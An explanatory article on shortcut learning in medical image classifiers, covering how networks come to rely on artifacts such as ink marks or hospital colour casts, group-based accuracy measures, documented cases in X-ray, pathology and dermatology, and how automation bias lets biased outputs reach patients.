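# Correcting medical image classifiers that are right for the wrong reasons

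## How a medical image classifier learns the wrong features

A medical image classifier is a computer program that assigns an image, such as a photograph of a mole, a chest X-ray or a microscope image of tissue, to one of a few diagnostic categories. Most today are neural networks, and nobody writes diagnostic rules into them. Instead, developers collect thousands of images with known diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match those diagnoses. The procedure uses only the images and the diagnoses, not the reasons a doctor would give for them. A network can therefore learn to rely on something that often appears with the disease but isn't a sign of it. For example, dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside suspicious moles, so a network can arrive at the correct answer by detecting the ruler.

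The network processes an image in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The results are the layer's activations. Early layers detect features such as edges and patches of colour, deeper layers combine these into larger patterns, and the last layer turns the result into a score for each diagnosis. The activations of an inner layer can also serve as coordinates, so that each image becomes a point in what researchers call the latent space, which has one dimension for each activation.

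Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the average error over the training images,

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, t_i\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the output for image $i$, $t_i$ is its diagnosis and $\ell$ is a penalty for being wrong. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. Every image counts the same in this average, and the formula has no term for how the network reached its output.

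A spurious correlation is a link between an image feature and the diagnosis that holds in the training data even though the feature, called an artifact, is not a sign of the disease. Rulers and ink marks are localised artifacts, since one could draw an outline around them, while a colour cast or a shift in brightness is unlocalised because it extends over the whole image. A shortcut is a decision rule that depends on an artifact. This is also called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that appeared to answer arithmetic questions but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. A classifier is "right for the right reasons" when its correct answers depend on signs of the disease.

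### A classifier with two numbers

A toy example makes the difference concrete. Take a classifier for skin lesions whose last inner layer holds only two activations. The first, $a_1$, measures evidence of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer: it is positive when the lesion looks malignant and negative when it looks benign. The second, $a_2$, equals 1 if a colour patch lies beside the lesion and 0 if there is none. Suppose that in the training images the patches lay almost only beside benign lesions, and that training arrived at

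$$\text{score} = a_1 - 2\,a_2,$$

with "malignant" as the output whenever the score is above 0.

A melanoma with $a_1 = 1.5$ scores 1.5 without a patch, and the classifier detects it. With a patch beside the same lesion, the score is −0.5, and the classifier misses it. The same happens to every melanoma with $a_1$ between 0 and 2.

A benign lesion that looks slightly suspicious might have $a_1 = 0.5$. Without a patch, it scores 0.5 and the classifier wrongly calls it malignant. With a patch, it scores −1.5 and the classifier is correct for the wrong reason. Training would give the patch a negative weight because of lesions like this one. As long as patches appear only beside benign lesions, subtracting 2 from the score corrects some errors and causes none.

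Two kinds of test set can distinguish these cases. A clean test set contains images without the artifact, so the toy classifier's accuracy there depends on $a_1$ alone. A biased test set contains images in which the artifact is misleading, here melanomas with a patch beside them. On these images, the classifier detects only the melanomas with $a_1$ above 2. A wide gap between the two accuracies is a sign that the classifier relies on a shortcut.

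### Why training settles on the artifact

The toy example assumed the bad weight. An example from Delzer and Bender (2026), *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, helps show how a real network acquires one. They used images from two hospitals in Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images that show either healthy tissue or breast cancer metastases. One hospital's images have a pink cast, and the other's tend towards purple. In the "symmetric" version of the data, 98% of the healthy images come from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous images from the other. Delzer and Bender engineered this imbalance, but it could plausibly arise if one hospital mainly did preventive examinations while the other mainly treated patients who already had a diagnosis.

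Of 800 training images, 784 follow the pattern linking colour to diagnosis and 16 break it, eight for each diagnosis. A rule that uses only the colour is therefore right 98% of the time.

An untrained network gives every image a probability of about 0.5, so its average cross-entropy loss is 0.69. A rule that uses only colour and is 98% confident lowers the loss to 0.10. Colour alone therefore achieves about 86% of the possible reduction in training loss.

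Once the network has learned the colour rule, little error remains to drive further learning. Under cross-entropy, an image's influence on the weights is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct answer. At the start, that gap is 0.5 for each of the 800 images, a total of 400. After the network learns the rule, the gap is 0.02 for each of the 784 images that fit it and 0.98 for each of the 16 exceptions, a total of about 31. The remaining error that could drive the network to learn about the tissue is therefore about a thirteenth of what it was, and half of it comes from 16 images, which a network with millions of weights can memorise.

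The argument so far assumes that the network learns colour before it learns the signs of cancer. It does so because colour is easier to compute. If both were equally easy, the network would learn the signs of cancer, since they are right for all 800 images and colour is right for only 784. The first layers can compute an image's average colour almost from the start of training. The network can recognise the look of a metastasis only after training has adjusted the weights of many layers to work together, and by then the error that would have driven those adjustments is mostly gone. When several features predict the label, networks trained on average error tend to end up using the simple ones, which researchers call simplicity bias.

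The calculations above are simplified. A real network fits several features at once and will usually learn some of the tissue signal too. One has to measure how much it learns.

### Why the usual test does not reveal it

Developers normally divide their images at random into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set, so all three contain the same spurious correlation. Delzer and Bender's validation set had 200 images with the same 98-to-2 pattern, so a classifier using only colour would score 98% on it. Their network, a standard design called ResNet-18, scored 99.0%, which would have seemed excellent to anyone who checked only that score.

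A better measurement begins by sorting the images into groups. Each image has a diagnosis and an artifact label, a yes or no for the presence of the artifact (here, which of the two hospitals the image came from), and the pair of them is the image's group label. Two diagnoses and two artifact labels make four groups. Average-group accuracy is the mean of the four accuracies and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of them,

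$$\text{AGA} = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{g} \text{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{WGA} = \min_{g}\, \text{Acc}_g .$$

A group of eight images carries as much weight in these figures as a group of four hundred.

On a balanced test set with 1,700 images in each of the four groups, the network that had scored 99.0% averaged 55.3% accuracy across the groups and 9.2% on the worst group. A rule that used only colour would get two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong, for an average of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%, so the network had learned very little beyond the colour of the stain. Random guessing would give 50% on every group, far better than the network did on its worst. The network had classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, which is consistent with memorisation.

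The validation set did contain a hint that the network had learned the wrong features. It included two images from each of the two rare groups, and the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. Since overall accuracy was 99.0% on 200 images, the network made only two errors, which were the two images in one of the rare groups. But two images are easy to overlook, and checking accuracy by group requires knowing the groups first.

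Delzer and Bender repeated the exercise with other images and other unwanted features at the same 98-to-2 ratio. All figures below are percentages for the uncorrected networks.

| Task | Unwanted feature | Validation accuracy | Average-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic squares, dark or bright | Background brightness | 97.5 | 51.1 | 1.8 |
| Faces, smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0 | 51.3 | 7.3 |
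| Camelyon17, healthy or cancerous | Colour cast of the hospital | 99.0 | 55.3 | 9.2 |
| Faces, blond or not | Gender | 92.0 | 72.7 | 38.2 |

The simplest unwanted feature causes the most damage, and gender, which a network must infer from many facial details, causes the least. This fits simplicity bias but is not a clean test of it, because the last row has both a more complex unwanted feature and an easier target, since hair colour is easier to detect than a smile or a metastasis.

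The strength of the correlation also matters. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, healthy images come equally from both hospitals, and only the cancerous images are unevenly split. A colour rule is right for at most 74% of the images, so the network has to use the tissue to do better. Its average-group accuracy was 75.4% and its worst-group accuracy was 42.1%, which is still poor but far above 9.2%.

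Camelyon17 also shows a limit of dividing test sets into clean and biased ones. The division works for artifacts that can be absent, such as a ruler beside a mole. But every stained slide has some colour, so it is arbitrary to call one hospital's colour the artifact and the other's its absence. Group accuracies are the more natural measure for artifacts of this kind.

### Documented cases

Delzer and Bender put their correlation there on purpose. The medical literature contains a fair number of cases where nobody did.

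The best-known example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers scored their networks by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with the disease above a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

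The same network scored higher on the combined test set than on either hospital's images alone, where it scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. This is what one would expect if the network were detecting the hospital rather than pneumonia, since most comparisons in the combined set are between a sick Mount Sinai patient and a healthy NIH patient. A model that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on that set. The hospital was also easy to detect, as a network correctly identified it for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones.

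Zech and colleagues also ran something close to a controlled experiment. They drew samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two sources, held the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. Strengthening the spurious correlation improved the internal result and widened the gap between the internal and external results. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia, but the gap is too large to be explained by that imprecision.

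Cropping out visible marks would not stop a network from identifying the hospital where an X-ray was taken. The networks that Zech and colleagues studied responded to a metal token that radiographers place on the patient, but they could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Using images from only one hospital would not have solved the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy, and the two departments had different rates of pneumonia. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one set of images with its greys inverted.

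The same problem was more extreme in many COVID-19 detectors, which research groups trained on X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Any systematic difference between the two collections then matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive images, gathered from websites and figures in publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They reported that it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from another hospital system. To check for other explanations, they tried simpler networks and a test that counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen evidence of the disease in it. The gap remained in both cases.

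They then edited the images directly, which gives stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy because it isolates the feature. They took one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative X-ray and swapped the small letters marking left and right between the two images. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. They also swapped random patches of the same size a thousand times, and almost none of those swaps had so large an effect. This was a single pair of images, so the exact sizes mean little, but changing the letters should have had no effect.

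DeGrave and colleagues expected better results from a second data set, in which positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain and the same research team, but networks trained on it also failed on images from other sources. It seems to matter who assembles the images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes test networks that check a data set for one kind of shortcut at a time. It reports shortcuts of sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular set that computer scientists assembled, but none in three sets that medical professionals curated. A set without those two shortcuts can still contain others.

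Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how surgical ink on the skin affects a commercial melanoma classifier that, they note, had approval as a medical device in Europe. They used three image sets of 130 lesions each. The ink, gentian violet, raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles and caused more false alarms. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) describes the loss of specificity, the share of harmless lesions that the classifier correctly clears, as significant. A likely explanation is that doctors mark the lesions that already worry them, so ink is associated with melanoma in the training images. The effect is the opposite of that of the patch in the toy classifier, which lowers the score and leads to missed cancers.

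Some misleading features come from treatment. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays labelled with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, show the chest tube used to treat it. A network may learn to detect the tube, which is far more conspicuous than the edge of a collapsed lung, and then miss the condition in an emergency patient who has no tube yet. The researchers offer this as a warning and did not measure it. The correlation holds in every hospital, so testing at a different one would not expose the problem.

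A classifier can also learn features of the patient instead of signs of the disease. *Unlearning Spurious Correlations in Chest X-ray Classification* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2023) examines a public set of chest X-rays in four categories, where every image of viral pneumonia came from a child between one and five years old. Young children have visible growth zones at the ends of their bones, so a network can recognise this category from the shoulder. The trained network scored 95% on test images from the same set. Heatmaps, which mark the regions that contribute most to an output, showed that only about a third of the most important 5% of pixels lay in the lungs. For the pneumonia images, the heatmaps concentrated on the shoulder joint. Heatmaps are indirect evidence, and a decisive test would require X-rays of adults with viral pneumonia, which the data set does not contain.

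Sex is a subtler possible shortcut than age. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, even at new hospitals. If the disease is more common in the same sex at both the training and test hospitals, a detector could use sex as a shortcut and still pass an external test. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) used sex as the unwanted feature in a benchmark on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with about 100,000 training X-rays. Across the paper's three data sets, how much models relied on the shortcut depended on how strongly the unwanted feature was correlated with the diagnosis in training, as Zech and colleagues had found for hospitals.

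A classifier can learn the wrong features even from a small, carefully labelled dataset. Delzer and Bender used 1,507 unmanipulated microscope images of ovarian follicles. The correct way to tell a resting follicle from a growing one is to count the layers of cells around it, but growing follicles are also usually larger, and size alone gives the right answer for 82% of the images. Their network reached 84.5% accuracy on the test images overall and 48.1% on the group it classified worst, though the test set had only about 150 images, so the second figure is based on few cases.

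### Whether bigger models and more data help

The mechanism gives little reason to think that only older or smaller networks are vulnerable. Ten times as many images from the same two hospitals, with the same imbalance, would leave the colour rule exactly as accurate as before. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* says of the field at large that shortcut learning is not exclusive to certain architectures and that more data does not necessarily cure it. More varied data can help, because images from a third hospital, or from more patients who break the pattern, weaken the correlation itself.

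Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general collection of images, is not a reliable protection either. The pneumonia and COVID-19 networks both started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large database of everyday photographs, and both still learned shortcuts. Medical foundation models are pretrained on far larger collections, often with text alongside the images. This richer pretraining could reduce the artifact's advantage by making the true signs of disease easier to compute, but it could equally make the hospital easier to recognise. Which effect is larger has to be tested, since results from networks pretrained on ImageNet do not settle it. Developers who then train such a model on labelled images from a few hospitals are again minimising average error on data in which the hospital may predict the diagnosis.

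## How biased predictions reach patients

A shortcut harms a patient only if it makes the classifier wrong about that patient, a clinician accepts the output, and the resulting decision delays necessary treatment or starts unnecessary treatment. Someone can stop the error at any of these steps. Researchers have studied clinicians' responses to wrong outputs much more closely than the effects on patients.

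### When the correlation breaks

A shortcut fails for the few patients who don't fit the pattern, even in the hospitals that supplied the training data. At a new hospital it can fail completely. If all the slides there had the same colour cast, the colour rule from the Camelyon17 example would give every patient the same diagnosis.

A change much smaller than a move to a new hospital can make a classifier fail. According to *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), networks that detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, can learn to rely on the ECG cables on the patient's chest. If a ward began removing the cables before taking X-rays, the network could start to miss cases even though neither the disease nor the scanner had changed.

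A model's accuracy can also depend on who takes the image. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators examined the same five patients with ultrasound, and the model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Since the patients were the same, the variation probably came from how the operators acquired the images, though the model was not necessarily relying on a shortcut. Five patients are also too few for a precise estimate.

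*From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of radiology AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found that 44.9% had gone through software updates. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser's warning that even experienced readers who are used to a system that performs well might overlook a change after an update to the mammography machine or the AI.

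It can take years to find out whether a medical image was read correctly. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used pathology or three years of follow-up to establish the correct answers for its test mammograms. A hospital can shorten the wait by running the classifier on its own archived images with known outcomes before anyone acts on the outputs. Whether this test reveals that the classifier relies on a shortcut depends on what the hospital measures.

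### Which patients the errors fall on

In this invented example, a clinic uses a classifier on 1,000 patients with suspicious moles, of whom 50 have melanoma. Twenty of the melanomas have ink beside them. The training images came from a practice that inked harmless moles for follow-up photographs, so ink lowers the melanoma score, the reverse of the effect that Winkler and colleagues measured. The classifier detects 90% of the unmarked melanomas and 30% of the marked ones.

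| | Melanomas | Detected without the shortcut | Detected with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Marked with ink | 20 | 18 | 6 |
| Total | 50 | 45 | 33 |

The shortcut raises the number of missed melanomas from 5 to 17, so sensitivity, the share of melanomas that the classifier detects, falls from 90% to 66%. If the classifier correctly clears 855 of the 950 harmless moles with or without the shortcut, overall accuracy falls only from 90.0% to 88.8%. Two random samples of 1,000 patients would often differ by that much by chance, so a clinic that monitored only accuracy would probably see nothing unusual.

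If the ink raised the score instead, the harm would be unnecessary biopsies. If 100 of the harmless moles carried ink and the classifier cleared only half of those, false alarms would rise from 95 to 135, and 40 more people might have a biopsy they didn't need.

Averages are more misleading in medicine than in low-stakes uses such as film recommendation. A person who gets hundreds of film recommendations a year will find enough good ones to make up for the bad. A patient typically gets one output about one lesion. If that lesion is a marked melanoma, the classifier has a 70% chance of missing it, and its good performance on other people does not help the patient.

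The affected patients may also belong to a group that medicine already serves badly. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that sex, age and race can act as unintended predictors in chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal photographs and brain scans. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the computer scientist Jenna Wiens gives the example of data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on those data could learn that being female means a lower risk, and clinicians who relied on it would amplify the original bias.

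Counting errors separately for each group would reveal both problems, but few manufacturers publish such counts. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 631 devices, 91.3% of those it covered, had no reported bias assessment. Some manufacturers may have assessed bias but not reported doing so.

### What clinicians do with a wrong output

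Clinicians know more about the patient than the image shows and can overrule the classifier. Automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system even when other evidence contradicts them, weakens this safeguard.

Shortcuts make this worse because they produce confident errors. If a network learns a rule that was right for 98% of its training images, it will also assign a probability of around 98% to its predictions on images where the rule fails. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports interviews in which 17 of 22 participants worried about AI that is wrong but seems certain. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes usually come with signs, such as uncertainty in the voice.

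In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained models to rely on the wrong features, which makes their experiment the closest to the problem of shortcuts. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

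Each participant was to assess two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a biased model. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers also randomly chose about half of the participants to receive explanations, shown as heatmaps laid over the X-ray. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

| Prediction | Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
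|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | None | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model | Heatmap | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | None | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model | Heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Biased predictions lowered accuracy about four times as much as standard predictions raised it. If these effects carried over to practice, assistance without heatmaps would still raise average accuracy as long as fewer than about a fifth of the predictions were biased, since 2.9/(2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20. A shortcut that biases predictions for 2% of patients would be well below that threshold. The hospital's average accuracy would improve, but those patients would get worse diagnoses than they would without the system. The experiment used written cases and no real patient depended on the answers, so clinicians in practice might be more careful or more hurried.

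*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found larger effects among radiologists. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

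| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the danger. Every reading came with a suggestion, so part of the gap may reflect how much correct suggestions helped readers. Choosing a neighbouring category is also a smaller error than missing a cancer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists of all levels are susceptible, but it is not a reliable measure of how much accuracy they lose in ordinary practice.

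Taib and colleagues used a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with it. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 harmless cases in which it had marked something as suspicious.

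On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also fixed their gaze on points in the image slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. But on the AI's false alarms, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked without AI. With AI, only two did, even though the AI had placed three marks on it.

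The study is small, and because the unassisted reading always came first, practice or memory may have affected the second round. Still, the difference between the two kinds of error makes sense, because a reader can inspect a spot the AI marks and disagree, but has no particular place to check when the AI marks nothing.

This suggests that the direction of a shortcut's bias matters a great deal. An artifact that raises the score, like the ink in Winkler and colleagues' study, causes false alarms that an experienced reader may dismiss. The patch in the toy classifier lowers the score, and so does a missing chest tube if the network has learned to look for the tube. The resulting errors give the reader no alarm to check.

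If the rates from Taib and colleagues applied to the 17 melanomas that the classifier missed in the invented clinic, doctors working alone would catch about 12 of them, and doctors who had seen the classifier's output would catch about 7. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from mammograms and may differ for moles.

Less experienced readers are worse at dismissing false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

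Wrong advice from people can mislead physicians too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. But a biased classifier can affect more patients than a confident colleague with a blind spot, because it can be used in many hospitals.

### Whether an explanation exposes the shortcut

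A natural remedy is to show clinicians why the classifier reached its output. The expectation is that they will disregard a prediction if a heatmap marks the ruler instead of the mole. According to the University of Michigan's account, the FDA has issued guidance asking developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians who are shown biased predictions. The conditions favoured the explanations, because the biased models' heatmaps highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bones whose low density is a sign of age, in patients being assessed for lung and heart disease. Explanations reduced the loss of accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even the top of that interval is less than two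 thirds of the 11.3 points lost to biased predictions. Jabbour attributes the result to the need for clinicians to understand both the explanation itself and what it is communicating.

A clinician who notices that the heatmap highlights the wrong area learns that the model's reason is bad, but not whether its answer is wrong. The patient whose heatmap highlights the collarbones may still have pneumonia. The right response is to ignore the output completely and start again from the X-ray, but that is difficult after seeing the model's score.

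Artifacts that are not confined to one part of an image would not show up clearly in a heatmap. A colour cast, for example, covers the lesion as well as its surroundings, so a network that responds to the colour can produce a heatmap centred on the lesion. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* uses the phrase "illusion of interpretability" for heatmaps that match clinical intuition even though the model is fragile. Sánchez also points out that such explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and that different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

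Studies of models without a deliberate bias don't show much benefit from explanations either. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with heatmaps as well, but the gain from heatmaps was not statistically significant. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated gestational age with the help of a model. Adding explanations did not significantly change how much they relied on the model or said they trusted it, but their confidence in their own estimates went up.

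Explanations can help clinicians catch some errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study that varied whether the AI's recommendations were correct. Clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the wrong ones. But the review also reports over-reliance in 3 of the 11 studies in which trust otherwise matched the AI's competence, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short. Only one study discussed here directly tested whether explanations let clinicians catch a shortcut, and the results were poor.

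Heatmaps are more useful to developers than to doctors. Hagos and colleagues used them to find the shoulder-joint shortcut, but they were comparing many images and looking for this kind of problem, while a doctor seeing one patient cannot make that comparison.

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports Thomas Dratsch's suggestion that systems show clinicians the probability of each output. This should help with images that are hard for the model, but when the model relies on a shortcut, the probability may be high because the artifact is there.

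Physicians can still be misled by AI errors after training. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received language model suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unmodified suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI, though in experiments with fictitious tissue samples and diseases.

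### From the decision to the treatment

Once a clinician has accepted a wrong output, the consequences depend on whether it was a false alarm or a missed disease. A patient with a false alarm about a mole has further tests, and a biopsy will usually correct the error, though the patient is left with a scar after some anxious weeks. A patient who is wrongly cleared goes home and may come back only when the mole has visibly changed, by which time a melanoma can have grown deeper and become harder to cure. In respiratory failure, both harms can happen together. If a clinician mistakes heart failure for pneumonia, the patient may receive unnecessary antibiotics while the heart condition goes untreated.

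The hospital also learns about false alarms more often than missed cases, because biopsies expose false alarms but hardly anyone takes a biopsy of a mole that the clinic has cleared. Missed cases therefore stay in the records as harmless until the disease becomes apparent. If developers use those records to train the next version of the classifier, some marked melanomas will be labeled benign, which strengthens the spurious correlation.

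An independent second opinion can stop a biased prediction from reaching a patient. In UK breast screening, two readers assess each mammogram. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* describes a large NHS study that replaced one of the two with an AI system. A third expert had to settle disagreements more often than with two human readers, which adds work, but each disagreement is also a chance to notice that the AI relied on a shortcut. This safeguard works only if the human reader forms a judgement before seeing the AI's. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

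Another option is to lower the threshold at which the system raises an alarm. Taib and colleagues advise vendors to prioritise avoiding missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms, but to do so without adding prompts. Median reading time in their study was 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. A lower threshold works poorly against a strong shortcut. To catch every melanoma that the toy classifier misses because of the patch, one would have to lower its threshold from 0 to −2, and it would then classify many clearly harmless moles without a patch as malignant.

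### The same error at every site

Doctors make mistakes for different reasons, so a second doctor has a fair chance of noticing them, but copies of one classifier all make the same mistake. If 100 clinics like the invented one used the same classifier, they would miss 1,200 additional melanomas among 100,000 patients. A doctor who saw 50 of those patients would encounter, on average, fewer than one of the additional misses and could not recognise a pattern.

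Poor performance can go unnoticed on this scale, as it did with the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses hospital records rather than images to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its problem was not a known shortcut. According to Sánchez, hundreds of US hospitals used the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Clinicians using it saw alerts one patient at a time and could not judge its accuracy across a population.

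Clinicians' own skill, the last check on the system, may also decline as they use AI. Sánchez reports a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists who examined the bowel for precancerous growths called adenomas. They found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI in the three months after. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so a change in the patients could account for some or all of the decline. If the effect is real, a hospital that discovered a shortcut and switched the classifier off would not immediately regain its earlier performance.

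In Hall's article, Clauser proposes that each institution regularly evaluate its AI on a separate set of images that represents its own patients. To detect a shortcut, this set would need to include enough cases that break the pattern, such as melanomas with ink.

### Trials in which AI assistance helped

Despite the experiments with wrong advice, the best evidence on breast screening favors giving clinicians AI support. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

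If readers in the trial had relaxed whenever the AI marked nothing, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds. The rate of these interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, and the researchers concluded that AI support was no worse on this measure. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity stayed at 98.5%. This is consistent with the results of Taib and colleagues, who chose their cases so that the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers, because readers may well do worse on the cancers an AI misses but better overall if it misses few.

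Sánchez also reports that in one colonoscopy trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency physicians improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases. According to the same paper, junior doctors stand to gain the most from correct alerts and lose the most from incorrect ones.

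But an average over 100,000 women can hide a group for whom the system fails, just as overall accuracy did in the melanoma example. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, the developer's own account of the NHS study, reports no notable systematic disparities by age, ethnicity, breast density or socioeconomic status. This is reassuring about those groups but less informative about patients whose images have a mark or were taken with an unusual scanner setting, because nobody counts these patients as a group until someone suspects that the artifact matters.

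### Recorded harm

There seems to be no published case of recorded harm to a patient being traced to a known shortcut in an image classifier. One may exist in a court file or an internal hospital inquiry, but the literature on shortcuts relies on test sets and experiments.

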